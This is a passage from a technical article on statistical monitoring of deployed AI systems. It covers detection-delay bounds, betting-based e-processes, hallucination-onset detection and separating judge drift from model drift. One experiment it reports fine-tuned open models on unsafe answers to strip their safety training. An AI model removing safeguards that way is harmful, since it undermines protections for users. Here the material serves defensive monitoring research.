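The same holds for filters, summaries, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and judges. A score loses no information about the change only if it preserves the likelihood ratio of every output. Watching one slice of requests doesn't break the rule, because the ignored requests carried no evidence about this fault. If a score seems to contain more information than the raw output, it includes new data, such as a server name or a user's complaint.

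Processing answers through an imperfect judge can greatly increase the minimum delay. Suppose a judge flags 80% of faulty answers and 5% of good ones. When the true fault rate rises from 1% to 2%, the share of flagged answers rises from 5.75% to 6.5%. Compared with observing the faults directly, using the judge's flags reduces D from 0.0039 to 0.0005. At an ARL of 1,000,000, this increases the minimum delay from about 1,800 answers to about 10,400. Although the judge is right about most answers, its false flags outnumber the real faults and make the change harder to detect.

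Processing can also remove the evidence completely. Suppose a system gives wrong answers 5% of the time and refuses 5% of the time, and an update changes these rates to 2% and 8%. A monitor that records all three outcomes (right, wrong and refused) can detect the change in about 470 answers. If it only records whether the user got a right answer, the rate is 90% both before and after the update. D is then zero, so waiting longer doesn't help. An alarm will still go off eventually, but only at the rate of false alarms.

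A score can keep all the evidence and still detect a change slowly, because CUSUM adds scores together and so depends on their sizes as well as their order. Itkin (2026) proves in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* that a CUSUM built on any bounded score accumulates evidence at an effective rate of at most D, and reaches D only if the score is the log-likelihood ratio, apart from a change of scale and a constant. A score that ranks outputs perfectly but gives mild and severe signs of a fault nearly the same weight will still be slow.

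### When the conditions don't hold

The classical theory assumes that observations are independent, that they follow one fixed distribution before the change and another after it, and that the change is sudden and permanent. AI systems often break the first assumption. Twenty answers from the same conversation can all go wrong for the same reason, in which case they provide much less evidence than twenty from separate conversations. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky note, Tze Leung Lai extended the bound to dependent data in 1998, on the condition that the average evidence per observation settles to a constant, which then replaces D.

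The formula also requires D to be finite. If a fault never happened before the change, D is infinite and the formula gives a delay of zero. A single case is enough to prove the change, but the monitor still has to wait for it, which takes 100 answers on average at a new fault rate of 1%.

Operators rarely know what the system will do after a change, so a common approach is to search at every step for the new distribution and start time that best explain the recent data. To limit computation, such a monitor usually searches only a fixed window of recent observations. According to Wang and Xie, the window must hold at least ln(ARL)/D observations if it is to add no detection delay in the long run, where D is calculated for the smallest change worth detecting. A monitor that uses only the last 500 answers is therefore badly suited to detecting a change that takes thousands of answers to show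 up.

The old behaviour may be uncertain too. Ram and Ramdas consider an operator who knows only that it belongs to some set of distributions, and who wants the promised ARL for every member of the set. Their bound replaces D with the divergence from the nearest member, the one hardest to distinguish from the new behaviour. Suppose the old fault rate was 1%, but the operator can only be sure that it was at most 1.2%. If the rate rises to 2%, the detector must distinguish 2% from 1.2% instead of from 1%. D drops from 0.0039 to 0.0022, and the simple formula gives a delay of 6,100 answers instead of 3,500. A rise from 1% to 1.1% has a divergence of zero, because the operator had already allowed for a rate of 1.1%.

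For scores between 0 and 1 whose old average was at most a known limit, Ram and Ramdas also build a detector that attains the new bound as the ARL grows. It works without knowledge of the new distribution or the exact old one. If the average score rises to Δ above that limit, each observation provides at least 2Δ² nats of information, so a rise of 0.05 provides at least 0.005. The ARL guarantee holds at any setting, but the delay is again shown to be optimal only as the ARL grows.

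The ARL itself may be the wrong measure for somebody who monitors a product for a fixed period. A CUSUM with an ARL of 1,000,000 has about a 63% chance of a false alarm within a million observations, and a fixed threshold makes one certain in the end. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, instead limit the chance of any false alarm in the whole period to α. They measure latency, the number of observations within which the alarm comes with high probability, such as 95%. For a long period of *T* observations, the latency is at least about

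(ln *T* + ln(1/α))/*K*

where *K* is the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio after the change. For a rise from 1% to 2%, with a million observations and an α of 5%, *K* is 0.010 and the bound is about 1,700 answers.

*K* is always larger than D, so this bound allows a shorter delay than it would with D in its place, and a real detector may need considerably longer. Huang and Veeravalli propose a CUSUM whose threshold rises slowly over time. They prove that its latency grows in proportion to ln *T*, as the bound does, but not that it reaches the bound.

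### A test on hallucinations

Itkin's June 2026 study compares the theoretical minimum delay with the delays that real detectors achieve. The change to be detected occurs within a single answer, when a language model starts to hallucinate (state things that its source text doesn't support). The mathematics is the same as for a behavioural change in a deployed system, but here the observations are tokens.

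The data come from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people marked the hallucinated passages. Of the 2,700 answers in the test set, 943 contain at least one hallucination. For every token, the detectors receive 33 measurements, including the probability the model gave the token and a check of whether the text follows from the source. Itkin estimates that these measurements carry about 3.5 nats per token. At an ARL of 100 tokens, the minimum delay is then ln(100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens.

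The best detector took 11.5 tokens on average to detect the change, about nine times the least delay that the information allows. It runs a CUSUM on the output of a recurrent network, which reads the tokens in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. Itkin started from a simple linear classifier that scores each token separately and added one improvement at a time.

| Improvement | Mean delay if detected (tokens) | Reduction | 95% interval |
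|---|---|---|---|
| A learned, nonlinear score for each token | 30.8 to 17.9 | 12.9 | 8.8 to 17.0 |
| Accumulating the scores with CUSUM | 17.9 to 13.4 | 4.5 | 1.8 to 7.1 |
| Context from earlier tokens | 13.4 to 11.5 | 1.9 | −1.0 to 4.7 |

The better score accounts for two-thirds of the improvement. Accumulation helps less, and the effect of context could be due to chance. When Itkin retrained the detectors with five different random seeds, accumulation still saved 3.4 tokens on average, and context saved 0.9, give or take 1.6.

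These delays exclude the onsets that a detector missed. The recurrent network with CUSUM caught only 24% of onsets, while the nonlinear classifier without CUSUM caught 40%, so part of the apparent gain in speed may come from excluding the harder cases. Itkin also reports delays of 56 to 66 tokens when each miss is counted as the number of tokens left in the answer.

The false-alarm setting was also very loose. An average answer has about 120 tokens, so an ARL of 100 means more than one false alarm per answer. An alarm before the onset counts as a miss, which must explain some of the low catch rates. If the onset were at token 60 of a 120-token answer, an alarm that went off at random once per 100 tokens on average would catch it 25% of the time, with an average delay of 27 tokens. If that onset position is typical, the best detector doesn't catch more onsets than the random alarm, but it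 is clearly faster when it catches one.

Itkin traces most of the ninefold gap to the score. The network's score accumulates evidence at an effective rate of only 0.78 nats per token, out of the estimated 3.5. That alone would raise the delay to 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of about two comes from the strong correlation between successive scores, which the formula ignores. Rescaling the score can't change its rate, and reshaping it to match the true frequency of hallucinations raised the rate by only 12%. Itkin then added a measurement that compares each sentence with five fresh answers from the same model. It contributed an estimated 0.83 nats, but the retrained detector was no faster.

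One explanation is that the 33 measurements differ between faithful and hallucinated text more in their spread than in their averages. The difference in averages amounts to only about 0.4 nats, and a running total of one score mostly detects shifts in the average.

The 1.3-token minimum is uncertain. It is based on a figure of 3.5 nats, which was calculated by assuming that the measurements are independent and follow bell curves. A CUSUM built on the same assumption took 41 tokens. A method without the bell-curve assumption gave 2.8 nats, or a minimum of 1.6 tokens. Neighbouring tokens also share much of their evidence, which should push the true minimum higher. Itkin concludes from this that the real gap is at least as large as reported, but a higher minimum makes the gap smaller.

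## Tests that can be read at every moment without inflating false alarms

Repeating a test raises the chance of a false alarm. Testing by betting avoids this by keeping one running measure of the evidence, which anyone can check after every observation.

### A bet against "nothing has changed"

Suppose a chatbot normally gets 10% of test questions wrong, and a bettor suspects that the rate has risen to 30%. The bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes it on each answer in turn. A wrong answer is three times as likely at the suspected rate as at the old one, so it multiplies the money by 3. A right answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.778. If the rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. The bettor may change the bet after every answer, as long as each bet is fixed before the next answer arrives and has an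 average multiplier of at most 1 under the old rate.

Here is an invented run of eight answers:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Money | 0.78 | 2.33 | 1.81 | 1.41 | 4.23 | 12.70 | 9.88 | 29.64 |

To keep the chance of a false alarm at or below α, the monitor raises the alarm when the money reaches 1/α. If α is 5%, the threshold is 20, and the monitor raises the alarm at the eighth answer.

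Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, guarantees that if nothing has changed, the chance of the money *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. Suppose a bettor starts with one unit and plans to stop on reaching 20. If that happened more than one time in 20, the bettor would end up with more than one unit on average, which the terms of the bet rule out. The inequality covers all future checks at once, so checking more often cannot raise the chance of a false alarm above α.

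Statisticians call such a running account an e-process. Formally, it is a quantity *W* that never goes below zero, depends only on the observations so far, and satisfies

*E*₀[*W*(*T*)] ≤ 1

for every stopping time *T* and for every distribution that counts as "nothing has changed". That last condition lets the method work when nobody knows the old behaviour exactly.

After a real rise to 30%, the logarithm of the bettor's money grows on average by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, here 0.154 nats per answer. Reaching 20 requires growth of ln(20), or 3.0 nats, which takes about 20 answers. This estimate holds only if the bettor starts when the change does.

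### Never, or not often

A bettor who starts too early loses almost all their money, just as CUSUM's total would sink without its reset at zero. If the change comes after 1,000 normal answers, the bettor needs nearly 800 answers at the new rate to make up the loss and reach 20, instead of about 20 answers.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by sending in a new bettor with a fresh unit of money at every observation. Let *L*ₙ be the multiplier from observation *n*. If all the bettors use the same bet, their combined money is

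*M*ₙ = *L*ₙ × (*M*ₙ₋₁ + 1), starting from *M*₀ = 0

Raising the alarm when the bettors' combined money crosses a threshold is the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, a classical relative of CUSUM. Following only the richest bettor gives CUSUM, with its total expressed as money instead of nats. At the same threshold, the Shiryaev–Roberts rule always raises the alarm at least as early as CUSUM.

The combined money isn't an e-process, because more money enters the game all the time. It is an e-detector, which means that

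*E*₀[*M*(*T*)] ≤ *E*₀[*T*]

The bettors can't expect to hold more than they have paid in. If the alarm sounds when *M* reaches *b*, then *b* ≤ *E*₀[*M*(*T*)] ≤ *E*₀[*T*], so the average run length (ARL) is at least *b*. With a threshold of 1,000, detecting the chatbot's change takes about ln(1,000)/0.154 ≈ 45 answers, whether the change comes after ten normal answers or ten thousand.

Over years of monitoring, an e-process with α at 5% has at least a 95% chance of never raising a false alarm, while an e-detector will usually raise one eventually but limits how often it does. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) proves that an e-detector also limits how early false alarms come. With a threshold of *b*, the chance of one within the first *t* observations is at most *t*/*b*. A high ARL alone doesn't guarantee this, because a monitor that raises the alarm at the first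 observation half the time, and otherwise waits until the 2,000th, still has an ARL of about 1,000. An e-detector with a threshold of 1,000 has at most a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at the first observation.

A monitor can add new bettors and still keep the stricter guarantee. Shin and colleagues note that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below α if the bettors' starting sums add up to no more than one unit. Later bettors then have to start with less, and the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the onset time. For example, bettor *j* could start with 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)) of a unit. The bettor who joins at the 1,000th answer would then start with about a millionth of a unit and need 13.8 more nats, or 90 more answers, to reach the threshold than a bettor who starts with a full unit.

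### What the guarantee assumes

These methods can work with few assumptions. For example, Shin and colleagues used the points difference in each game to look for an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that the difference stayed within 80 points either way and averaged −1 or worse before the improvement. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, their method raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

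Other versions assume more, such as the conformal test martingale, which ranks each new score against earlier ones and bets that the ranks will be unusual. Its false-alarm guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the scores is equally likely while nothing changes. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) points out that e-processes can be built for other assumptions, but whichever assumption a monitor uses must hold for its data.

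Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a conformal monitor on scores that were not exchangeable. They attached it to forecasting models that kept correcting themselves on five real data streams, including weather and road traffic. All 135 runs raised an alarm, although with α at 5%, no more than about 7 should have done so if the scores had been exchangeable. The real streams may have drifted, so some of the alarms may have been correct. But the full system also raised alarms on all 60 artificial streams without any drift. When the team gave the monitor independent random scores instead, at most 1 run in 60 raised an alarm.

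The monitored scores depended on one another, partly because the forecaster kept learning from the data. Replacing the test with an e-detector didn't help. It raised alarms in all 135 recorded runs, even with a threshold of 100,000. Han and Qu recommend counting such a monitor's alarms on data without a change before deploying it. Chatbot traffic that differs between weekdays and weekends could break exchangeability in much the same way. An auditor who chooses the prompts can avoid that problem by drawing them at random.

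### Two versions side by side

Richter and colleagues use betting to compare a baseline model with its current version. They send each prompt to both and score the two answers, *b* for the baseline and *b′* for the current version. A small neural network φ turns each score into a number between −½ and ½, and each prompt multiplies the money by

(1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b′*))/e^ε

where ε is the tolerance for differences between the two sets of scores. After each batch of prompts, the network trains on all the pairs so far to find the function that would have earned the most, and the next batch uses that function. Since training never includes the answers about to be bet on, the bet stays fair.

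If the versions differ by no more than ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε. This is no more than the divisor, e^ε, so the bettor can't expect to gain. The division subtracts ε nats from the log of the bettor's wealth at each prompt. At the strict tolerance of 0.0038, it subtracts 3.8 nats over 1,000 prompts, more than the 3.0 needed for an alarm. At the loosest tolerance tested, 0.076, it subtracts 76. A change only slightly larger than the tolerance therefore takes a very long time to detect.

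For the toxicity study, the team fine-tuned Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma models on unsafe answers to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each during fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, which made it more toxic as a side effect. The translation study compared Llama models with Aya, a family of multilingual models. All the tests used an α of 5%.

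| Comparison | Tolerance | Prompts per run | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training removed, versions closest to the baseline | 0 | up to 2,000 | almost 80% |
| Llama 3 8B tuned on unrelated tasks | 0.0038 | up to 4,000 | all |
| Translation, Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B | 0.0072 | 100 | nearly all |
| Translation, Llama 3 70B and Aya 23 35B | 0.0604 | up to 600 | 0 of 10 |
| The same model with different random seeds | 0 | up to 4,000 | under 5% |

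The test needed fewer prompts to detect versions further from the baseline. If the tolerance is zero, halving a small change should roughly quadruple the number of prompts needed. Adding random noise to the toxicity scores also increased this number, though the detection rate eventually reached the same level.

The fourth row shows the effect of a generous tolerance. Aya's average translation score was 55% higher than Llama's, 0.1227 against 0.0792. But adding worked examples to the prompt raised Llama's score almost as much, to 0.1206, and the team had set the tolerance to allow for that difference. The distance used to set the tolerance is also hard to estimate. In one check on toxicity, the estimate for the more heavily altered models was still rising when the network had trained on all the available data.

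The team compared the false-alarm rates of the betting test and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test repeated after every batch. Over 24 runs on each of three unchanged models, the betting test raised one false alarm and the repeated test raised four. With only 72 runs per test, that difference could easily be chance, so the proof is a better reason to trust the betting test.

A count of a few hundred prompts measures how much evidence a comparison needs, but how long a change goes unnoticed also depends on when the testing happens. In these experiments, every answer from the current version came from after the change, as it would for an auditor who knows when an update went out and starts testing straight away. An auditor who runs 500 prompts every Monday might finish in minutes, but a change at a random time would still happen three and a half days before the next test on average. Each audit would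 also be a new test with its own 5% risk of a false alarm, so Ville's inequality would no longer cover the whole series.

Keeping one account open from before the change doesn't solve the problem either. At the strict tolerance, 10,000 prompts to an unchanged model would lower the logarithm of the account's value by at least 38 nats on average, and the network would have trained almost entirely on pairs with no difference to learn. An e-detector would avoid the accumulated loss by continually starting new accounts, but Richter and colleagues didn't test one.

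### Narrow measures and broad ones

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe a trade-off between sensitivity and breadth. A measure aimed at one expected change detects that change quickly but may miss others, while a broad measure, such as how far each text is from typical texts, covers more changes but is less sensitive to each. They argue that teams face this choice because the usual guarantees against false alarms require them to fix the measure in advance.

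In the chatbot example, if the error rate rises from 10% to only 15%, the bettor who expected 30% loses 0.049 nats per answer on average because of the wrong guess, even though the change is real. A bettor who expected 15% would gain 0.012 nats per answer and reach 20 units after about 245 answers. If the rate had risen to 30%, the bettor who expected 15% would have needed 37 answers, compared with 20 for the one who expected 30%.

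Splitting the starting money equally between the two bets covers both the large and the small change. Each half then has to grow to 20 by itself, a factor of 40, which takes another ln(2), or 0.69, nats of evidence. The delay becomes about 24 answers for the large change and 300 for the small one. In general, dividing the money equally among *K* bets raises the evidence needed by at most ln(*K*) nats. The same formula applies when an operator watches 125 slices of traffic without knowing which one is faulty.

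Covering a short list of possible changes therefore takes little extra evidence, but a longer list can take substantially more. At an ARL of 1,000, covering 1,000 kinds of change doubles the evidence needed, from 6.9 to 13.8 nats. At an ARL of a million, it increases the evidence needed by only half. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that one detector can match the best possible delay for every change, as the ARL grows without limit, exactly when a countable list of bets comes arbitrarily close to the best growth rate for each change. The paper also gives cases in which no such list exists. Even where one does, the result describes very long ARLs and doesn't remove the need for extra evidence at an ARL of a few hundred.

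### Learning what to bet on

Nobody can write down in advance every way that a text might change. Zhou and colleagues instead let the bettor learn from the stream. At each step, the bettor guesses when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to distinguish the observations before that point from those after it. When the next observation arrives, the bet pays the classifier's score for it minus the average score the same classifier gives to a calibration set, a sample of observations from before monitoring began. If *r* is this difference, the money follows

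*M*ₙ = (1 + *M*ₙ₋₁) × (1 + 0.5*r*)

The calibration set is used in place of the unknown old distribution, so the bet is only approximately fair. Zhou and colleagues prove that the ARL guarantee holds as the set grows without limit. In simulations, 30 calibration observations were enough to keep the ARL above its target, even when that target was 10,000.

That average can hide early false alarms caused by an unlucky calibration set. For a fixed score with the same spread as in one of their simulations, about one in six calibration sets of 30 has an average score at least 0.04 too low, which makes the bet profitable even when nothing has changed. At a target of 10,000, these sets typically produce a false alarm within 700 observations. The average over all sets stays high because the lucky ones almost never produce a false alarm. At a target of 300, the problem is small, and the simulated alarm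 times were close to those obtained when the old average was known exactly.

The experiments used restaurant reviews, photographs of birds, and clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe. They tested four adaptive monitors. One learned from embeddings and another from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks embeddings down into a few active features. The third, LLM-concept, used GPT-4.1 mini to propose yes-or-no questions about what might have changed. The fourth was an ensemble that averaged LLM-concept with the embedding monitor. The fixed monitors measured distance from typical examples, or similarity to a written description of either the true change or an unrelated one.

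Zhou and colleagues plot the delays as curves over a range of ARLs and compare them by rank. For scale, the third column below gives ln(300)/D, the approximate delay at an ARL of 300 for a monitor that counts the changed attribute perfectly and knows its rates before and after the change.

| Stream | Change | ln(300)/D (observations) | Fastest adaptive monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambience rise from 52% to 88% | 19 | LLM-concept, then ensemble |
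| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | 10 | Ensemble, then LLM-concept |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | 6 | Ensemble, then LLM-concept, with the others close |
| AI scribe notes | The vendor updates the model | unknown | Ensemble and embedding |

Every adaptive monitor was faster than the fixed ones on the reviews, the scribe notes and white crowns. For yellow bills, the fixed monitor with a description of the true change was about as fast as the embedding and autoencoder monitors. On the reviews, that kind of monitor was slow even with a description of the true change, because the description translated poorly into a direction in embedding space. LLM-concept, which had to find the change itself, was only slightly slower than an oracle that was given the true difference between the average embeddings.

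The scribe study is the closest to real monitoring. In February 2026, a vendor updated the model used by the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, and disclosed little beyond the date. Each observation was the set of edits a clinician made to one draft. LLM-concept mostly learned questions about unneeded content, and the share of notes for which the answer was yes fell from 79% to 60% on average. Rheumatologists also reported that the new drafts contained less unnecessary information. The embedding monitor raised the alarm sooner, but the operations team found LLM-concept more useful because it suggested what had changed. LLM-concept was expensive, at a median of $13.59 for a stream of 250 notes.

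Even the fastest monitor might take many days to detect a change, because the department produced only 300 notes in the 60 days before the update and 190 in the 60 days after. The monitor would need three weeks to collect 30 notes for calibration and another 75 before the first bet, and it couldn't raise an alarm during that time. After the update, a detection delay of 50 notes would last about 16 days.

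The comparison has several limitations. The team drew each period's notes from a pool instead of replaying them in calendar order, which removes the kind of dependence that made Han and Qu's monitor fail. They checked false alarms on unchanged reviews and photographs but not on unchanged scribe notes, and for LLM-concept they relied on an argument from the design instead of a direct test. The monitors had the same nominal ARL, but their actual ARLs could differ. The fixed monitors also used a different betting rule, so adaptation may not explain the whole gain in speed.

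Adaptive betting reduces but doesn't remove the trade-off between sensitivity and breadth. LLM-concept did best when one describable attribute changed, and embeddings did best when the whole structure of the notes changed, so a team still has to choose how to represent the data. The ensemble makes that choice less risky. It raises the alarm no later than when either of its two members reaches twice the threshold, so it needs at most 0.69 nats more evidence than that member would need alone. But neither member can detect a change that its representation leaves out.

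All the artificial changes were also large. If an attribute rose from 2% to 4% of answers, even a monitor already set to count that attribute would need about 720 observations to detect it at an ARL of 300, but the longest streams ended 300 observations after the change. An adaptive bettor would also have to learn what to count from the same few cases, so a narrow monitor is probably still faster for rare harms that a team can name in advance.

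## Telling a change in the model from a change in the judge

Suppose a judge scores a chatbot's helpfulness, and the average score falls from 0.80 to 0.70 overnight. Either the chatbot got worse or the judge got stricter, and the scores alone can't show which. A team that guesses wrong will roll back a chatbot that works fine or dismiss a real fault.

### Judges change too

Most judges are commercial models behind an endpoint, so they can change in all the ways a product can. Google (2026) lists several swaps in the change log for its Gemini models. On May 6, 2025, requests for a version dated March 25 began going to a newer one, and on October 8, 2026, requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash began going to Gemini 3.6 Flash. After the 2025 swap, a developer posted a response on Google's forum, in the thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, whose version field gave the newer model's name. Anyone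 logging that field could have noticed the swap on the first call after it happened. This check is free, but it won't reveal a change that doesn't change the name, such as an edit to the scoring prompt.

A new version of the judge model can change scores substantially. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score the same 977 Brazilian practice essays on a 1,000-point scale. The average score changed by 19 to 133 points in all five comparisons between an older and a newer version of a model. The largest change was a drop between two versions of Claude Sonnet. On a dashboard, it would have looked like a sharp decline in the students' writing.

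### Items that the product can't affect

In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li starts from a monitor with two judges. A cheap judge scores every item, and a stronger one scores a random sample, which corrects the cheap judge's errors on average. For each combination of topic and scoring criterion, an e-process (a running account of the evidence) tests whether the average has fallen more than 0.05 below normal, on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter strong judge can set off this alarm just as a worse product can, so Li adds a check on that judge:

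1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside some old items that people have already scored. These are the anchors, and neither the items nor their human scores ever change.
2. The strong judge scores every anchor once. The average gap between its scores and the human ones becomes the baseline.
3. During monitoring, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, such as after every fifth live item.
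4. A second set of e-processes bets that the gap has moved up or down on each criterion. With five criteria that makes ten accounts, so keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 10% means waiting until one account reaches 100 times its starting sum.
5. If the main monitor raises an alarm first, the team waits for a fixed number of further items, called the guard window. The verdict is "judge" if the anchor check raises an alarm before the window closes, and "system" if it doesn't. An anchor alarm that comes first also means "judge".

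A worse product can't change the gap on the anchors, because the anchors don't involve the product. So if only the product has changed, the chance of a wrong "judge" verdict is at most 10%, however long the window is.

### Why the anchor check has to be faster

The opposite mistake has no such limit. When the judge becomes stricter, the main monitor receives the lower scores too, and it may raise its alarm well before the anchor check does. The verdict is wrongly "system" exactly when

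time of main alarm + guard window < time of anchor alarm

Li tested this on HelpSteer2, a public set of chatbot answers with human ratings. Each run had 1,200 items, with a change at item 300, and the strong judge sampled 30% of them. In 120 runs, Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, and in half of those runs the product also got worse. With 50 anchors and one re-scored every 20 items, the anchor alarm took a median of 420 items to go off, and 98 of the 120 runs wrongly received the verdict "system". With 200 anchors and one re-scored every 5 items, the median delay fell to 120 items and none of the verdicts were wrong.

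Making the main monitor more sensitive makes this mistake more likely. In a test with a real change to the scoring prompt and a 50-item window, wrong verdicts rose from 3% when the strong judge sampled few live items to 33% when it sampled 30% of live items. A team that uses a more sensitive monitor therefore also needs to make more anchor calls or wait longer for a verdict.

### Two real judge changes

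For the first change, Li replaced the original strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newer but smaller model. Li calls this a silent version bump, but it is a bigger change than the swaps above, which stayed within the Pro or Flash line. The new judge was more lenient, raising average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on four of the five HelpSteer2 criteria. For the second change, Li kept the original model but instructed it to be strict and to choose the lower score when in doubt, which lowered scores on four of the criteria by 0.04 to 0.15. Li then repeated everything with the same settings on TL;DR, a set of human-rated summaries of Reddit posts.

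With 200 anchors and one re-scored every 5 items, the anchor check flagged the lenient judge in 60 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 50 of 60 TL;DR runs. With 50 anchors and one re-scored every 20 items, it flagged the judge in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. None of these runs ended in a wrong "system" verdict, but the main monitor detects only falling scores, so a lenient judge was very unlikely to trigger it. A lenient judge instead does harm by raising scores, which can hide a real decline in the product.

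The stricter prompt is a better test of attribution. A longer guard window reduced the number of wrong verdicts:

| Guard window (items) | Wrong verdicts, HelpSteer2 | Wrong verdicts, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The method did better on TL;DR because the prompt lowered scores there by more, 0.10 to 0.23, which made the anchor check faster. (The paper's text gives 240 correct verdicts out of 240 for TL;DR, but its results cover only 120 runs.)

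The judge had changed in all 120 HelpSteer2 runs, and in half of them the product had also got worse. The method counts "judge" as the correct verdict in both cases, on the grounds that nobody can trust the main alarm while the judge is in doubt. Of the 110 correct verdicts, 57 came from the 60 runs where only the judge had changed. The other 53 came from the 60 runs where both had changed, and these verdicts left out a real fault in the product.

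The 60 runs in each condition also resample the same 1,498 items and the same judge change. They show that the method is reliable for these two changes, but not that it would catch every version change.

### Other detectors on the same anchors

Li also ran two older kinds of detector on the anchor scores. The first, a z-test, compares a rolling window of recent gaps with the baseline after every new score, at a 5% error rate and with no correction for repeated testing. The second, Page–Hinkley, is a relative of CUSUM and uses a threshold calibrated on 60 unchanged streams to give a 10% chance of a false alarm per run. The table gives the share of runs with an alarm after the change and, in brackets, the median delay in items.

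| Detector and dataset | False alarms, unchanged runs | Lenient judge | Stricter prompt | Artificial shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-process, HelpSteer2 | 3% | 97% (498) | 97% (370) | 97% (120) |
| E-process, TL;DR | 3% | 83% (555) | 100% (205) | 100% (140) |
| Z-test, HelpSteer2 | 75% | 73% (130) | 73% (138) | 73% (40) |
| Z-test, TL;DR | 67% | 83% (168) | 83% (72) | 83% (50) |
| Page–Hinkley, HelpSteer2 | 8% | 8% (555) | 65% (530) | 100% (295) |
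| Page–Hinkley, TL;DR | 3% | 40% (550) | 100% (248) | 100% (165) |

The z-test looks fastest only because it raises so many false alarms. In 16 of the 60 HelpSteer2 runs, it raised one before the change. Li calls the z-test the industry default without citing evidence, and it is a weak baseline. Page–Hinkley is a fairer comparison. It kept false alarms low but failed to detect the lenient judge in 92% of HelpSteer2 runs and 60% of TL;DR runs.

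The e-process's 97% seems to conflict with the 60 out of 60 reported earlier. This comparison probably leaves out alarms raised before the change, which would exclude two of the 60.

A delay of 498 items is six minutes on a service that handles 5,000 an hour and five hours on one that handles 100. The delay would probably cover more items if the judge had been stable for months, because the size of each bet depends on the average of the earlier gaps, so the bets adjust slowly after a long quiet period. Every change in the study came after only 60 anchor scores. By a rough calculation from the 498-item result, the same change would take about 1,100 items to detect if it came after 3,000 items, and about 3,200 if it came after 30,000. An e-detector should avoid most of this slowdown, but Li didn't test one.

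A simpler check may need fewer calls. Sunkavalli compared each essay's score from the new version with its score from the old one. Re-scoring 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The smallest change, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Li's check used about 100 anchor calls to detect the lenient judge. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Sunkavalli ran a single test at a known moment and the changes were different. But pairing the scores removes the judge's usual differences from human scores on particular items, which add noise to Li's gap. Stored scores from the old judge are also enough to show that something changed, and human scores are needed only to show whether the new judge is better.

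### Splitting by topic, and the price of cheaper sampling

The same paper tests how fast the main monitor detects a real fault when the judge stays the same. Li made one of HelpSteer2's six topics worse by substituting answers that the strong judge rated unhelpful and the cheap judge rated well. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected this mild version of the fault when the strong judge sampled 10%, 20% or 30% of items. A monitor split by topic missed it in almost every run at 10%, but detected it in half of the runs at 20% and in 72% at 30%.

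Pooling dilutes the fall, which can bring it within the tolerance of 0.05. If the topics were equally common and the pooled monitor used the same tolerance, helpfulness in one topic could fall by 0.30 without counting as a change, however much data the monitor had.

The next table shows how much longer the split monitor takes to detect a change when it uses cheaper sampling. Cost is relative to having the strong judge score everything. In the "rising" schemes, the strong judge samples more often as evidence of a fault builds up.

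| Sampling by the strong judge | Cost | Runs missed | Median delay if detected (items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item | 1.00 | 2% | 327 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 28% | 585 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 50% | about 660 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 98% | 789 |
| Rising from 10% | 0.28 | 53% | 706 |
| Rising from 5% | 0.23 | 82% | 710 |
| Rising from 2% | 0.21 | 95% | 750 |

The medians exclude runs that missed the change, and each run ended 900 items after the change. The figure of 789 comes from a single run. The scheme that rises from 10% is the best of the cheap ones. It is almost as reliable as a steady 20% and costs about 15% less.

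The anchor calls raise the cost of the 30% scheme to about 0.64. A guard window of 300 items also delays the verdict, but not the alarm. With the alarm coming a median of 585 items after onset, the team would wait until about 885 items after onset before attributing the change to the product.

### What the anchors leave open

The anchor check tracks the average gap, so it can miss large changes in a judge that barely move its average. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open models as judges of research proposals. The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, but its average over the whole pool moved by only 0.11. The new Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals the same score, which no adjustment to the average can fix. For a planned change of judge, they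 suggest about 200 calls on anchor items to check whether the scores have bunched together, whether the ranking has changed and whether the average has moved.

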